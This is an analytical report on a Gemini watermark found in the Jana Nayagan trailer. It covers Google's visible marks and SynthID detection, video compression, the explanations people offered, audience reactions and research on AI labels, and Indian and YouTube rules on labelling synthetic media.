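Google had set out its watermark policy on 20 November 2025, when it launched Nano Banana Pro, a new image model for Gemini. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, the star would stay on images made by free users and by subscribers to Google AI Pro, a paid plan. Google would leave it off images made by subscribers to AI Ultra, its top plan, and images made in Google AI Studio, a tool for software developers, because it said professionals need "a clean visual canvas".

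Watermarking in AI Studio seems to have been less simple in practice. In *Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Lashari complained that Google had started forcing the star onto Nano Banana Pro images. Another user replied that this happened only in AI Studio, and only to people who had not linked a paid account. The thread is undated, so it may describe a later change.

Google's AI videos had a different mark, the word "Veo", which is the name of the video model. Google's *We’re bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) announced that the company was adding this visible watermark to all videos except those that Ultra subscribers made in Flow, its AI film-making tool. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025), a fact-check of a fake news clip about a flooded pothole, found the mark in the bottom right corner, where Gemini puts the star on images.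 Dataconomy (2025) reported in July that videos made from photos in the Gemini app would have it too. Google was still using it in March 2026, when PiunikaWeb (2026) covered complaints from Ultra subscribers who had found it on their videos.

| Google tool and plan | Visible mark in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini app, image, free or AI Pro | star |
| Gemini app, image, AI Ultra | none |
| AI Studio, image | none by policy, though users reported a star |
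| Gemini app, video | "Veo" |
| Flow, video, AI Pro | "Veo" |
| Flow, video, AI Ultra | none |

Whoever made the picture was therefore probably using a free account or a Pro subscription. A production with a budget of at least ₹300 crore could have paid for Ultra, but a freelancer or junior editor may have made the picture with a personal account.

The star also suggests that Gemini produced a still image, since a video would have had the Veo mark or none. But most reports describe somebody loading a gun, and zooming in on a still would not produce that movement. If the star was on that shot, somebody probably fed the still into a video generator. According to Lashari, Flow can then treat the star as an object in the scene, so it stays in the picture and moves or distorts from frame to frame. Such warping or fading would help explain why one viewer could barely see the star at quarter speed.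 The smoother, less natural movement that Filmi Rangeela reported also fits an animated still, though Filmi Rangeela is a weak source.

NDTV (2026) reported that the star came just after the shot of the gun. If so, the shot of the gun being loaded could be ordinary footage, and the star could belong to a still image that the editor held for a fraction of a second. The editor would not have needed a video generator to make this sequence.

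A star on a shot from late 2026 would be less informative, because by then it could indicate a video as easily as a still. By the middle of that year Google had a newer video model, Omni, and *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, another forum post, complains that Omni's videos had the Gemini logo on them.

On 14 August, Google announced a setting that lets users hide the visible mark on images, videos and music, while SynthID stays in place. Android Authority (2026) reported that removing the mark had been one of the ten most popular requests when Josh Woodward, who runs Gemini, asked users for complaints. According to Thurrott, the setting does not apply where the law requires a visible mark. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* noted that Google had not listed those countries for the Gemini app. In its help pages for Flow,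 however, Google says residents of India, South Korea and Vietnam get the mark automatically. Thairath cited reports that Ultra subscribers in those three countries could still switch it off, which the Flow page does not mention.

### How SynthID works

Google puts SynthID on everything its AI tools make, whatever plan the user has. *SynthID-Image*, by Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes the version for pictures. It reports that the system had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

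After Gemini makes a picture, a second program, the encoder, adds a pattern by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a watermark from one picture to another. A third program, the decoder, can later check a picture for the pattern without the original. It gives the picture a score, and a higher score means the pattern is more likely to be there.

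Engineers train the encoder and decoder together, penalising them whenever the decoder misses a watermark or reports one in an unmarked picture. The visible difference between the original image x and the marked version f(x), written d(x, f(x)), must not exceed a fixed amount, ε. After the encoder marks a picture and before the decoder checks it, the training software alters the picture, for instance by resizing or compressing it, so that the pair learn a pattern that survives such changes. A stronger pattern would survive more of them, but people would begin to see it.

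Engineers must also choose a threshold, the score above which the checker reports a watermark. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more marked pictures. The method that Gowal and colleagues favour compares the new picture's score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked. Suppose four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one. The estimated chance of an unmarked picture scoring that high is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05 per cent, so a checker set to allow one false alarm in a thousand would report a watermark. The researchers make a similar comparison with marked pictures, and the checker can give an inconclusive result when the evidence is unclear.

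SynthID-O, a version of the watermark that Google offers to other companies, was tested on 10,000 photographs. Each one was put through 30 kinds of change, and the detection threshold was set to allow false alarms on 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. SynthID-O detected every watermark in unaltered images and 99.98 per cent after changes of random strength. When each change was at its harshest setting, it detected 99.72 per cent, compared with 83.37 per cent for the best rival. It detected 98.06 per cent in the hardest test, which combined several changes at their harshest settings.

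These are very good results, but Google was testing its own product, and the version it tested may not be the one in Gemini. The test also used single photographs, and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is a bigger problem for a film than for one picture. The *Jana Nayagan* trailer lasts 172 seconds, so at 24 frames a second it has 4,128 frames. Checking each frame separately at that threshold would produce about four false alarms on average, even if the trailer contained no AI images. A single positive frame would therefore mean much less than a run of them across one shot, although false alarms would probably cluster too, because neighbouring frames look alike.

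### What compression does to the pattern

YouTube compresses every upload, so the picture in the trailer had also been through video compression, which Gowal and colleagues did not test. Video formats such as H.264 save space by storing most frames as changes from neighbouring frames and by discarding fine detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, and an invisible watermark is this kind of detail.

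Researchers have measured how much compression damages other video watermarks. They usually set the strength of H.264 compression with a number called CRF, where a higher number means a smaller file and a worse picture. *SKeDA* (2026) tested how many of the hidden message's bits (ones and zeros) a decoder could still read correctly at CRF 30. The paper's own method recovered 96.87 per cent, while two older methods recovered 86.92 and 85.77 per cent. Guessing would get half the bits right, so even the older watermarks had not disappeared.

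Readability can drop abruptly as compression increases. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) reports that its watermark was read perfectly or almost perfectly on three clips at CRF 23 and 28, but could be verified on only one of them at CRF 32. Three clips are a very small sample. *COVER* (2026) treats compression as the main problem for video watermarks, on the grounds that a mark is useful only if it survives the processing a video goes through before it reaches viewers.

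None of these papers tested SynthID, so they cannot give a detection rate for the trailer. They do show why failing to detect the watermark would be weak evidence that the picture didn't come from Gemini. The picture may have gone through animation, editing, colour grading and at least one round of compression, and each step could have weakened the watermark. Detection is more likely if Google's own video model animated the picture, because that model would have added a new SynthID watermark to the video.

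### Who could have checked the shot

Anybody with a Google account could have looked for SynthID on the night of the trailer. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced the image check for all users of the app on 20 November. According to PPC Land, the video check followed on 18 December, which was sixteen days before the trailer. A user uploads a file and asks whether Google AI made it, and Gemini identifies the segments where it finds the watermark. Google limits each video to 90 seconds and 100 megabytes, so a viewer would have had to upload an excerpt of the trailer.

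Gemini's answer combines the SynthID scan with what Google calls its "own reasoning", so a user should look for an explicit statement that it detected SynthID and not rely on a general opinion that the picture looks artificial. Google explains in *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* that a positive result means its AI created or edited all or part of the picture. A negative result does not rule out Google's AI, although Google writes there that it does, because the company acknowledges on the same page that the watermark may go undetected after many alterations and that very small edits may not carry a detectable one.

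Nobody seems to have published a SynthID result for the shot. A check would still be worthwhile, and it would not need old screen recordings. If KVN only hid the visible star, the official trailer might still contain the SynthID pattern, with less damage than in those recordings.

The original image file would be better evidence because it may contain Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Google began attaching these to Nano Banana Pro images in the Gemini app the week it launched the model. Converting or sharing a file often removes the record, and one attached to a still would not normally survive in a finished trailer, but the person who made the picture may still have the original file.

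### Four explanations compared

People have offered, or could offer, four explanations for the star:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Gemini generated the whole image | No camera footage of the shot exists, and details such as fingers or the gun's mechanism may look wrong |
| Somebody edited a filmed frame in Gemini | The original frame exists, and the hands, gun and setting match other shots |
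| Somebody forgot to replace a placeholder | A finished version existed or was on its way, and the film or a later trailer uses it |
| A hoaxer added the star | The star appears in clips that people shared but never in the official trailer |

The hoax explanation is the easiest to assess. Anyone can draw a four-pointed star on a screenshot, so the viral images alone prove little. The star's absence from the trailer on Sunday morning also proves little, because the trailer would lack the star if the images were fake. The important evidence is from the hours in between, when the posts in LatestLY sent people to the exact second of the official trailer. A hoaxer would hardly have done that, because the video would have exposed the trick. The Sunday morning report in 123telugu and the before-and-after screenshots from NDTV also count against a hoax, as does KVN's silence, since it had strong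 reason to expose one. Somebody inside the production could have added the star as a prank, but there is no evidence of that.

It is much harder to tell whether an image was generated or edited, because Google used the same star for both. Yang (2025) reported in *Google Gemini image generation adds more editing tools, emphasizes character consistency* that Google said every image generated or edited in Gemini would have a visible watermark. SynthID would not distinguish them either. Some viewers wrote about an "AI generated shot", while another wrote that the editor had used Gemini "to edit a photo".

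The subject of the shot slightly favours a generated image over an edited one. An editor who already had footage of hands loading a shotgun could have used it instead of altering one frame in Gemini and animating the result for a second of film. Editing is more plausible if NDTV's order is right and the Gemini star was on a brief still, since an editor might well retouch a single frame.

Many uses also fall between generating an image and editing one. Nano Banana Pro could combine up to 14 pictures and keep the likeness of up to five people. An artist could have uploaded stills of Vijay, his costume and the gun and asked for a new close-up. The result would be a new image made partly from filmed material, and viewers could reasonably disagree whether to call it generated or edited.

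The placeholder explanation fits either kind of image, because it concerns why the picture was in the trailer, not how it was made. Google was promoting Nano Banana Pro for early planning, and its launch page shows a storyboard for a film scene. Storyboard18 argued that watermarks usually appear when people use a tool in "trial or testing modes" and are meant to be removed before release.

That is true of some software, but it is a poor description of Google's policy. The star was on images from Pro subscribers, who were already paying. Google put it there to help the public recognise AI images, and did not present it as something to remove before publication. Google left the star off in some products, including AI Studio, where developers try out its models. The forum thread gives Storyboard18 some support, since a star that appears only until the user links a paid account works rather like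 a trial watermark. But nobody can tell from the star alone whether an image was a test or one its maker considered finished. Storyboard18 was right that a watermark in a trailer does not prove that the film itself contains AI images.

Other evidence is mixed. An artist who intended to use Gemini pictures in finished work had a good reason to get a plan without the star, so its presence is mild evidence that the image was temporary. But a shot of hands loading a shotgun needs no elaborate effects, so there was little need for a placeholder. Filming had ended long before, so the shot may have been a cheap substitute for a pick-up, a small extra shot that a crew films later to fill a gap. NDTV quoted a viewer who works with AI suggesting this.

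KVN's decision to hide the Gemini star instead of replacing the shot is only weak evidence that it had no finished version. Replacing the shot would have meant a new upload and the loss of the view count, so a producer in a hurry on a Sunday morning could have chosen to hide the star even with the right shot ready.

Somebody most likely generated or heavily reworked a still in Gemini, using a free or Pro account, and then put it in the trailer, probably after animating it. It seems slightly more likely that the image was a substitute for a pick-up shot than a forgotten placeholder, but the evidence is too thin to rule out either. A filmed version of the same close-up in the finished film would change that judgement.

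### Why counting visible marks understates AI use

Counting the watermarks that viewers find is an unreliable way to estimate how much AI Indian film-makers use. In January 2026, an Ultra subscriber could make the same image in Gemini without a star. Other companies' tools may add no visible mark, and TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* gives ChatGPT's images as an example. People can also remove marks, either on purpose or through ordinary editing.

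Suppose a month's trailers contain 100 AI shots. If half come from tools that add no visible mark, and editors lose or remove nine out of ten of the remaining marks, the public will see five marks. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the total number of AI shots can't be calculated from the visible marks.

Checking for SynthID would find some of the missing shots, but only those that involved Google's tools. Some other companies have begun to adopt SynthID, but according to Google's help page, Gemini can so far recognise only content from Google's own AI. A trailer could therefore pass the check even if most of its images came from another company's software.

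The marks that viewers find come mostly from people who used a cheap or free account and failed to check the corner of the picture, so they are not a fair sample of AI use. A production that used far more AI, but with a better subscription and a more careful final check, would not appear in the count.

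## The public argument over the shot

Most people who saw the star took it as proof that somebody had used Gemini. They disagreed about whether that was wrong, and those who objected had different reasons. One post on X complained that the makers were taking the audience for granted, had not removed the logo, had used AI for "such simple shots" and were exploiting fans. LatestLY and other outlets quoted it without separating these complaints.

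Critics accused KVN of carelessness in leaving the mark in, stinginess on a very expensive film, contempt for film-making and the people who do it, and hiding the AI from the audience. These complaints need different answers. If somebody had cropped out the mark before the upload, the complaint about carelessness would have disappeared, but the one about hiding the AI would have been stronger.

Reactions were also mixed. Onmanorama reported that several users found the mistake funny and that one renamed the film "JanAI nayagan". 123telugu wrote that some of Vijay's fans were defending the use of AI while a larger part of the general audience was unhappy, though this was a reporter's impression early on a Sunday morning, not a count. ETV Bharat found plenty of praise for the trailer alongside the jokes about the watermark.

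### A mistake that anybody could see

The most common complaint was carelessness. Two NDTV articles, LatestLY and Kanchwala together quote posts from 19 accounts, and at least 11 of those accounts mention the makers' failure to notice or remove the logo. "Such a rookie mistake," wrote one user, who asked who the editor was. NDTV (2026) gave the most sympathetic version of the complaint, saying that fans had queued outside theatres to watch the trailer, which was supposed to give Vijay a proper send-off, and were most annoyed that the makers had taken the job so lightly.

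This criticism does not depend on a view about AI, since a microphone left in shot would have deserved it too. The watermark is also poor evidence that AI makes film-makers careless, because expensive productions made similar mistakes before image generators existed. In 2019 HBO broadcast an episode of *Game of Thrones* with a takeaway coffee cup on a banquet table.

The usual defence, as Storyboard18 suggested, is that a placeholder was left in by mistake. *The Limits of Disruption*, a study based on interviews with visual effects practitioners and on news coverage from the first half of 2025, gives this some support. It found that practitioners valued AI mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes, and used it much less for finished images, which have to be accurate, match the neighbouring shots and carry no legal risk. Image generators improved a good deal between that study and the trailer,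 so the study is only a rough guide to what an artist would have done in January 2026.

The placeholder defence answers the other complaints better than this one. If the image was temporary, nobody was trying to save money on the final shot or avoid paying an artist for it, but several people must have failed to notice that it was still there. If somebody had removed the star in time, a forgotten placeholder would still have been a mistake, but only the production would have known.

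### A cheap shot in an expensive film

@Cinee_Worldd, one of the accounts that Kanchwala quotes, wrote "Despite having 400 crs," referring to the film's budget. The point is much the same at the lower estimate of ₹300 crore. 123telugu reported a stronger version of the complaint, that the makers had relied on AI for a simple shot they could have filmed. The shot shows hands loading a shotgun, which a small crew could have filmed in an afternoon, using a double if Vijay was busy. AI probably saved the makers very little money by the standards of the film.

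Shubh Jain, the Vijay fan whom NDTV quoted on the possibility of a pick-up shot, wrote by contrast that tools like Gemini were becoming the "go-to" for creators under tight deadlines. Rajkumar Hirani, one of the most successful Hindi directors, has made a similar case for AI in general, saying in Variety India's *Ram Gopal Varma On Viral $200M AI Film Claim* that it can fill gaps film-makers could not address before and make production more cost-effective.

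This is a reasonable defence. Once a crew has disbanded, shooting one more second of footage means finding the gun and the costume again, matching the light and hiring people for the day, and there may not be time for that before a trailer's fixed launch date. But nobody from KVN has said that the trailer was running late.

The angry posts also read too much into the film's large budget. If Filmibeat's shaky breakdown of it is roughly right, KVN spent so much on Vijay that it had little left for images. That helps to explain a shortcut but doesn't excuse it, because KVN decided how to divide the money.

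People seem to care why an organisation uses AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI in social media posts, describes a study by Li and Lu of AI-generated news images. People responded more favourably when the reason given for using AI was to protect somebody's privacy than when it was to cut costs. Even so, they trusted the organisation less when it used generated images than when it used photographs. KVN would have struggled to give a reason as good as privacy for using AI in a shot of a pair of hands.

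The complaint about cost-cutting would still apply without the Gemini watermark, because the shot would still have been generated. It would not apply if the image was a placeholder for a shot that KVN had already filmed or meant to film.

### Ram Gopal Varma and the charge of laziness

Ram Gopal Varma, a veteran director of Telugu and Hindi films, said that "AI is making even the most passionate filmmakers lazy and careless," according to Deccan Chronicle. He added that technology was hijacking the creative process and warned that AI would be the death of cinema. The newspaper presented this as his response to the watermark, although the quoted words do not mention Vijay or the trailer.

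Deccan Chronicle's short report does not give his reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. A director filming somebody loading a gun has to decide where to put the camera, how steady the hands should be and how much of the face to show, and each choice affects how the audience sees the character. A person who types a request into Gemini can accept whatever comes back without making those choices. Someone who gets used to working like this may stop noticing the choices and stop looking closely at the result. On this view, the star was left in the corner because of that habit.

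That is plausible, but one shot isn't enough to test it. An artist may reject 50 generated images before accepting one, and a tired crew can film a close-up without much thought. Hirani, who wants to make a short AI film himself, told Variety India that a full AI film still takes considerable time and effort.

Varma doesn't reject AI either. In Bollywood Hungama's *Ram Gopal Varma calls AI a “tsunami*, he said he was using it "extensively" and asked why it mattered whether AI had generated an image if the quality was as good. After the video generator Seedance 2.0 launched, he called the technology positive and accused the industry of living in denial, according to Bollywood Hungama's *Ram Gopal Varma calls out film industry’s “denial” over AI*. In March he predicted that AI would soon make a spectacle like *Baahubali*, a big-budget Telugu epic, possible for ₹5 lakh (about $5,300), according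 to 123telugu's *A film like Baahubali can be made with just Rs 5 lakh* (2026).

These remarks do not strictly contradict Varma's earlier one, since a person can welcome a tool and still deplore what other people do with it. But his question about quality is also a good reply to his own charge, and to the X users who, NDTV reported, called the trailer "an absolute insult" to cinema. It is hard to say what the film has lost if viewers cannot see the difference.

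In June 2026, the Hindi film director Sanjay Gupta complained that effects teams were sitting idle while productions turned to AI "because it's cheaper than hiring people". He was writing about the industry in general, not this shot, in posts quoted in IANS's *Sanjay Gupta highlights how AI has turned into the industry's favourite shortcut* (2026). He called the practice laziness, not innovation. Gupta accepted that AI could make films better, but thought producers were mostly using it to make them cheaper.

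Film workers may also have little say over the use of AI. Those in India have not won anything like the AI terms that Hollywood's writers and actors got after their 2023 strikes. The Hollywood Reporter India's *The AI Revolution Hollywood is Fearing is Already Here* describes India as having no unions to slow the change, which is too strong, since the Film Employees Federation of South India has stopped Tamil shoots with strikes.

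In this case little work was lost, at most a day's for a small crew or a few days' for an effects artist. Gupta's argument is strong only if productions do this repeatedly. Most people on X were upset about other things. None of the 19 quoted accounts mentioned the workers, and those that discussed craft wrote about film-making standards.

Some users assumed a pattern from one shot and complained about "these AI Films". As Storyboard18 noted, the mark does not prove that the film itself contains AI images. A one-second shot is about 0.6 per cent of the trailer and would be less than 0.01 per cent of a three-hour film.

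But one marked shot can't show that the rest of the film was free of AI either. Three weeks after the trailer appeared, Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *AI invades Indian cinema* that it was still unclear how the makers had used AI in the trailer or the film. Several Indian film-makers, writers and producers told him that AI was already changing their work, from screenwriting to post-production.

### What the audience did not know

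One X user wrote that the editor "forgot to remove the evidence", implying that KVN had something to hide. The argument for this view is that viewers expect the images in a live-action trailer to be filmed or built by hand, and KVN, unlike the makers of Vijay's previous film, said nothing to correct that expectation.

In the film's defence, film-makers have long hidden how they achieve their effects. Trailers don't carry labels saying that an artist painted out a stunt wire or that a double took the fall. An anonymous pair of hands is also unlikely to have influenced anyone's decision to buy a ticket. This defence would be much weaker if Gemini had generated Vijay's face, because fans were paying to see him on screen for the last time.

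Many of the critics were in effect asking for better concealment. NDTV thought people were angry mainly because nobody had cared enough to hide the evidence, and @ichiranjeeb told KVN that it could at least have hired good editors and blurred the Gemini star. Someone who objects to being deceived should be glad that the editor failed to hide the mark. That objection would have been stronger if KVN had removed the mark in time, though viewers would not have known there was anything to object to.

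Few viewers would have guessed that the shot was made with AI. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test in which 11,123 people, recruited through a popular blog, judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those people were looking for AI in still pictures, while viewers of the trailer had about a second and no reason to be suspicious. Participants were also 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, so the fans who most enjoyed the trailer may have been the least likely to suspect AI.

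Producers also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. KVN might have lost some goodwill by disclosing that it used AI for the shot, though probably less than it lost by being found out.

### Experiments on AI labels

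People might have disliked the shot just because they knew it came from AI, even without the blunder or the budget. Experiments suggest this effect is real but often small.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit and some AI images had a label. On average, the type of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI, even when it was a real photograph, were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so part of the gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet. The result still fits the trailer quite well, because the Gemini star changed what viewers believed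 about a picture that most of them had not questioned.

An AI label has a smaller effect on art. In *Where does the bias begin?*, participants gave works labelled AI-made an average interest rating of 4.67, against 4.90 for works labelled human-made. Clues to a work's meaning had more than twice the effect, raising the average from 4.51 to 5.06.

In the experiment closest to film, described by its designers in Stuff (2025), 500 people in the United States rated AI-generated film pitches for how much they expected to enjoy the film and how likely they were to watch it. Half were told that AI had written the pitch. They showed no discernible bias against it, even when AI had also picked the director and cast. But accepting AI in a written pitch takes much less goodwill than accepting it in a finished trailer, and nobody in the experiment had caught a producer using AI without disclosing it.

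A trailer is an advertisement, and the research company MediaScience has studied how viewers respond to AI labels on a video advert. Marketing Dive reported that 63 per cent of viewers liked the advert with no label, compared with 70 per cent of those who briefly saw a text label and 56 per cent of those who saw an icon. The small star in the corner is much more like the icon than the text, but the study's icon was a deliberate disclosure. Differences of seven points could also partly be chance.

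Lower ratings do not always change what people do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that AI had. Those who believed AI wrote it rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

The experiments can explain why some viewers thought less of the shot once they had seen the watermark, but not why Gemini became a trending topic. The obvious mistake, the enormous budget and how much Vijay's farewell meant to his fans probably account for more of the reaction than a general dislike of AI images does.

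### Indian audiences and posts on X

Surveys give little reason to think that Indians are especially hostile to AI. BuzzInContent's *Indians lead the world in embracing AI influencers, YouGov finds* reports on a YouGov study of 17 markets. In it, 30 per cent of Indian respondents felt excited about AI over the coming decade, compared with 7 per cent across all the markets, and 27 per cent felt optimistic, compared with 16 per cent. More than half of the Indian respondents were likely to engage with posts by AI-generated influencers. But the respondents were urban Indians, according to YouGov's *Are urban Indians ready to embrace AI in 2025?* (2025), and the published figures do not cover AI images in films.

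In a British YouGov poll cited by Duke University, 48 per cent thought it acceptable for film-makers to use AI and 39 per cent did not. A majority accepted its use for visual effects. Americans seem warier. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found more discomfort than comfort with most uses of AI in film and television. Both results are weak evidence of what Tamil cinema-goers think, and no comparable survey of them seems to exist.

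Posts on X can't fill that gap. People who noticed nothing, or didn't care, had no reason to post, and journalists picked the most striking posts. As quoted, nearly all the posts from the 19 accounts are in English, with a little Hindi and Telugu and no Tamil, the language of the film's main audience. Some of the people mocking the trailer may also have supported rival stars, who had films opening the same week, or rival parties, with a state election a few months away.

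By contrast, MediaNews4U's *57% of the Hindi box office comes from audiences below the age* (2026) describes a proper audience survey, in which the research company Ormax questioned 2,000 cinema-goers to represent 28.5 million regular viewers of Hindi films. Ormax Media (2026) found that 40 per cent share memes about a film after seeing it in a cinema. That is a lot of people, but most of the audience does not even share memes.

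Online anger has also been a poor guide to ticket sales. After critics attacked the AI ending of *Raanjhanaa*, the cinema chain PVR Inox sold 35 per cent of the available tickets for the Tamil version in its release month, 12 percentage points above the 2025 average, according to Reuters' *AI is rewiring the world's most prolific film industry*. In the United States, the horror film *Late Night with the Devil* opened strongly even though users called for a boycott over three brief AI images, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Either film might have sold more tickets without the AI, and *Raanjhanaa* is an odd comparison for a new film because it was a re-release of an old favourite. Still, many people bought tickets to both films despite the complaints, or without having heard them.

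## Indian rules on labelling AI images, and whether they reach a trailer

KVN probably broke no law by leaving the AI shot unlabelled, because India's AI labelling rules were still a draft on 3 January 2026. The final version took effect seven weeks later. It makes AI companies and video platforms, not film producers, responsible for the labels, and it has no exemption for fiction. But YouTube already had its own rule on realistic synthetic video, and on a literal reading KVN should have disclosed the shot.

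### From the October draft to the February rules

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the draft on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. The ministry wanted to amend its 2021 rules for intermediaries, which are companies that host or carry other people's material. It was worried about deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people or events, and their use to spread misinformation.

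The draft applied to any information that a computer had made or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", as quoted by IIPRD, an intellectual property consultancy. It also required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of the picture, Outlook Business reported. On a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that would be a full-width band 108 pixels deep. The star that Gemini puts in the corner would have been far too small to meet this requirement.

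MeitY (2026) published the final rules on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. They define "synthetically generated information" more narrowly than the draft did. The term covers sound, pictures or video created or altered artificially or algorithmically with a computer. The material must appear real, authentic or true, and it must show a person or event that viewers are likely to take for a real one. A generated picture of an empty beach would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, however realistic it looked.

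| | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | any information | sound, pictures and video |
| Test | reasonably appears authentic or true | appears real and shows a person or event that viewers are likely to take for a real one |
| Visible label | at least 10 per cent of the picture | prominent and easy to notice, with no minimum size |
| Exemptions in the definition | none | ordinary editing, documents and teaching materials, accessibility |
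| Large platforms | must ask uploaders and check their answers | the same |

The definition does not mention AI. Photorealistic CGI that an artist built by hand is also made with a computer, so it could need a label too.

The exemption for editing covers routine or good-faith work, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, that does not materially change the meaning of the original. The ministry's guidance, reported by India TV (2026), gives removing background noise and transcribing interviews as examples. Another exemption covers documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including "illustrative, hypothetical, draft" content, as long as nobody creates a false document. The third covers using computers solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or picture quality, without generating or altering any material part of the original. None of the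 three mentions film, drama, satire or art.

### Who must label, and what happens if they don't

The labelling duty falls on any intermediary whose service lets people make, publish or share synthetic material. That includes Google for Gemini, and the wording is wide enough to include YouTube. The intermediary must label the material prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool. It must not enable anyone to remove the label or the metadata. This is probably why Google automatically puts a visible mark on work that people in India make in Flow, its film-making tool.

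Large platforms must also ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic before it goes up, check the answer by technical means, and label the video if the answer or the check shows that it is. Indian Startup News (2025) gives the threshold as more than five million registered users in India and names YouTube as an example. The draft rules limited the checks to "reasonable and proportionate" ones (MeitY, 2025), and the final text kept the phrase.

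The rules set no fine for a missing label. A large platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic material through has failed in its duty of care. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, notes that it may then lose its safe harbour, its legal protection from liability for what its users post. That threat is serious when the material is defamatory or fraudulent, but much weaker for a harmless shot in a trailer, because there would be little to sue over.

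Uploaders face more risk from the platform than from the ministry. A platform that learns of a missing label must act quickly and can, for example, take the video down or suspend the account. A user who makes unlawful material, such as a forged document or a deceptive fake of a real person, may also face prosecution under other laws.

### Proposals since February

A correction in MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, changed only references to criminal statutes. The ministry's April proposal matters more for film. ThePrint reported that it would replace "prominent visibility" with a label that stays on screen "throughout the duration of the content", and that the public had until 7 May to comment. DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels* reported that digital rights groups were concerned about how many amendments the ministry was considering at once.

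It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the continuous label. In August the junior minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that the existing rules require "clear labelling" and traceable metadata, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Later that month an official told the Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring in another proposed rule separately. This rule would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If it became law, the ministry could settle how the labelling rules apply to fiction by issuing a short advisory.

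The government has also asked streaming services and online news publishers to take greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content, in an advisory that Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reported on 4 November. The advisory does not obviously apply to a producer uploading a trailer to its own YouTube channel.

### YouTube's own disclosure rule

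YouTube's rule applies to the uploader directly. Until May 2026 it covered realistic material that somebody had "meaningfully altered or synthetically generated", with AI or any other tool. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, in a version from April 2026 that was probably much the same in January, lists three kinds of content that uploaders had to disclose:

- words or actions falsely attributed to a real person
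- altered footage of a real event or place
- a realistic-looking scene that did not actually occur

YouTube did not require uploaders to disclose unrealistic content, such as somebody riding a unicorn, or minor edits, such as colour changes and background blur. They also did not have to disclose a generated backdrop that made a car look as if it were moving. But they did have to disclose adding a celebrity to a famous car chase from a film, so YouTube evidently did not exempt all film material.

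An uploader who ticked the "altered content" setting got a label in the video's description, which viewers see only if they expand it. In *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, YouTube promised a more prominent label on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as news and elections. YouTube reserved its penalties, which included removing videos, for people who consistently failed to disclose.

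YouTube changed the rule in May, according to MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026* (2026). The upload form now asks whether the uploader used AI, so CGI made without AI no longer has to be disclosed. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* no longer lists the car chase as an example, but it still has no exemption for fiction. A label may now appear on the video player if the AI content is photorealistic. YouTube may also add a label automatically if its systems detect AI or if the file has Content Credentials, the signed record of its origin. The uploader can usually reverse a mistaken label, but not one that came from Content Credentials.

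### What the CBFC asks of producers

The CBFC does not appear to ask producers to declare AI use in a film or trailer. It does regulate publicity. Film Information's *CBFC advisory asks producers to indicate certificate category on film publicity materials* (2026) reported in March that producers must show a film's certificate category on all publicity and use only its certified title. The CBFC's notices to producers over the years cover matters such as smoking warnings, subtitles and the mockery of disabled people, but apparently not AI.

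Using AI evidently does not prevent a film from getting a certificate either. The board gave a U/A certificate to *Love You*, which The Statesman's *‘Love You’ becomes world’s first fully AI-made film* described as the first AI-made film approved for Indian cinemas.

The government has shown little interest in changing this. The junior information minister, L. Murugan, answered a question in the upper house of parliament about AI and scriptwriting. Storyboard18 interpreted his reply to mean that the government would not, for now, amend the Cinematograph Act to cover AI in the creative process (*No plans to regulate AI in scriptwriting yet, govt tells Rajya Sabha*). Even an amended Act might not apply to a trailer like KVN's, because the Act governs films and trailers shown in cinemas, and a producer needs no certificate to put a trailer on YouTube.

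### A man with a gun, January 2026

Suppose an editor uses Gemini to generate a realistic one-second shot of a man holding a gun for a fiction film's trailer, and a producer uploads the trailer to YouTube on 3 January 2026.

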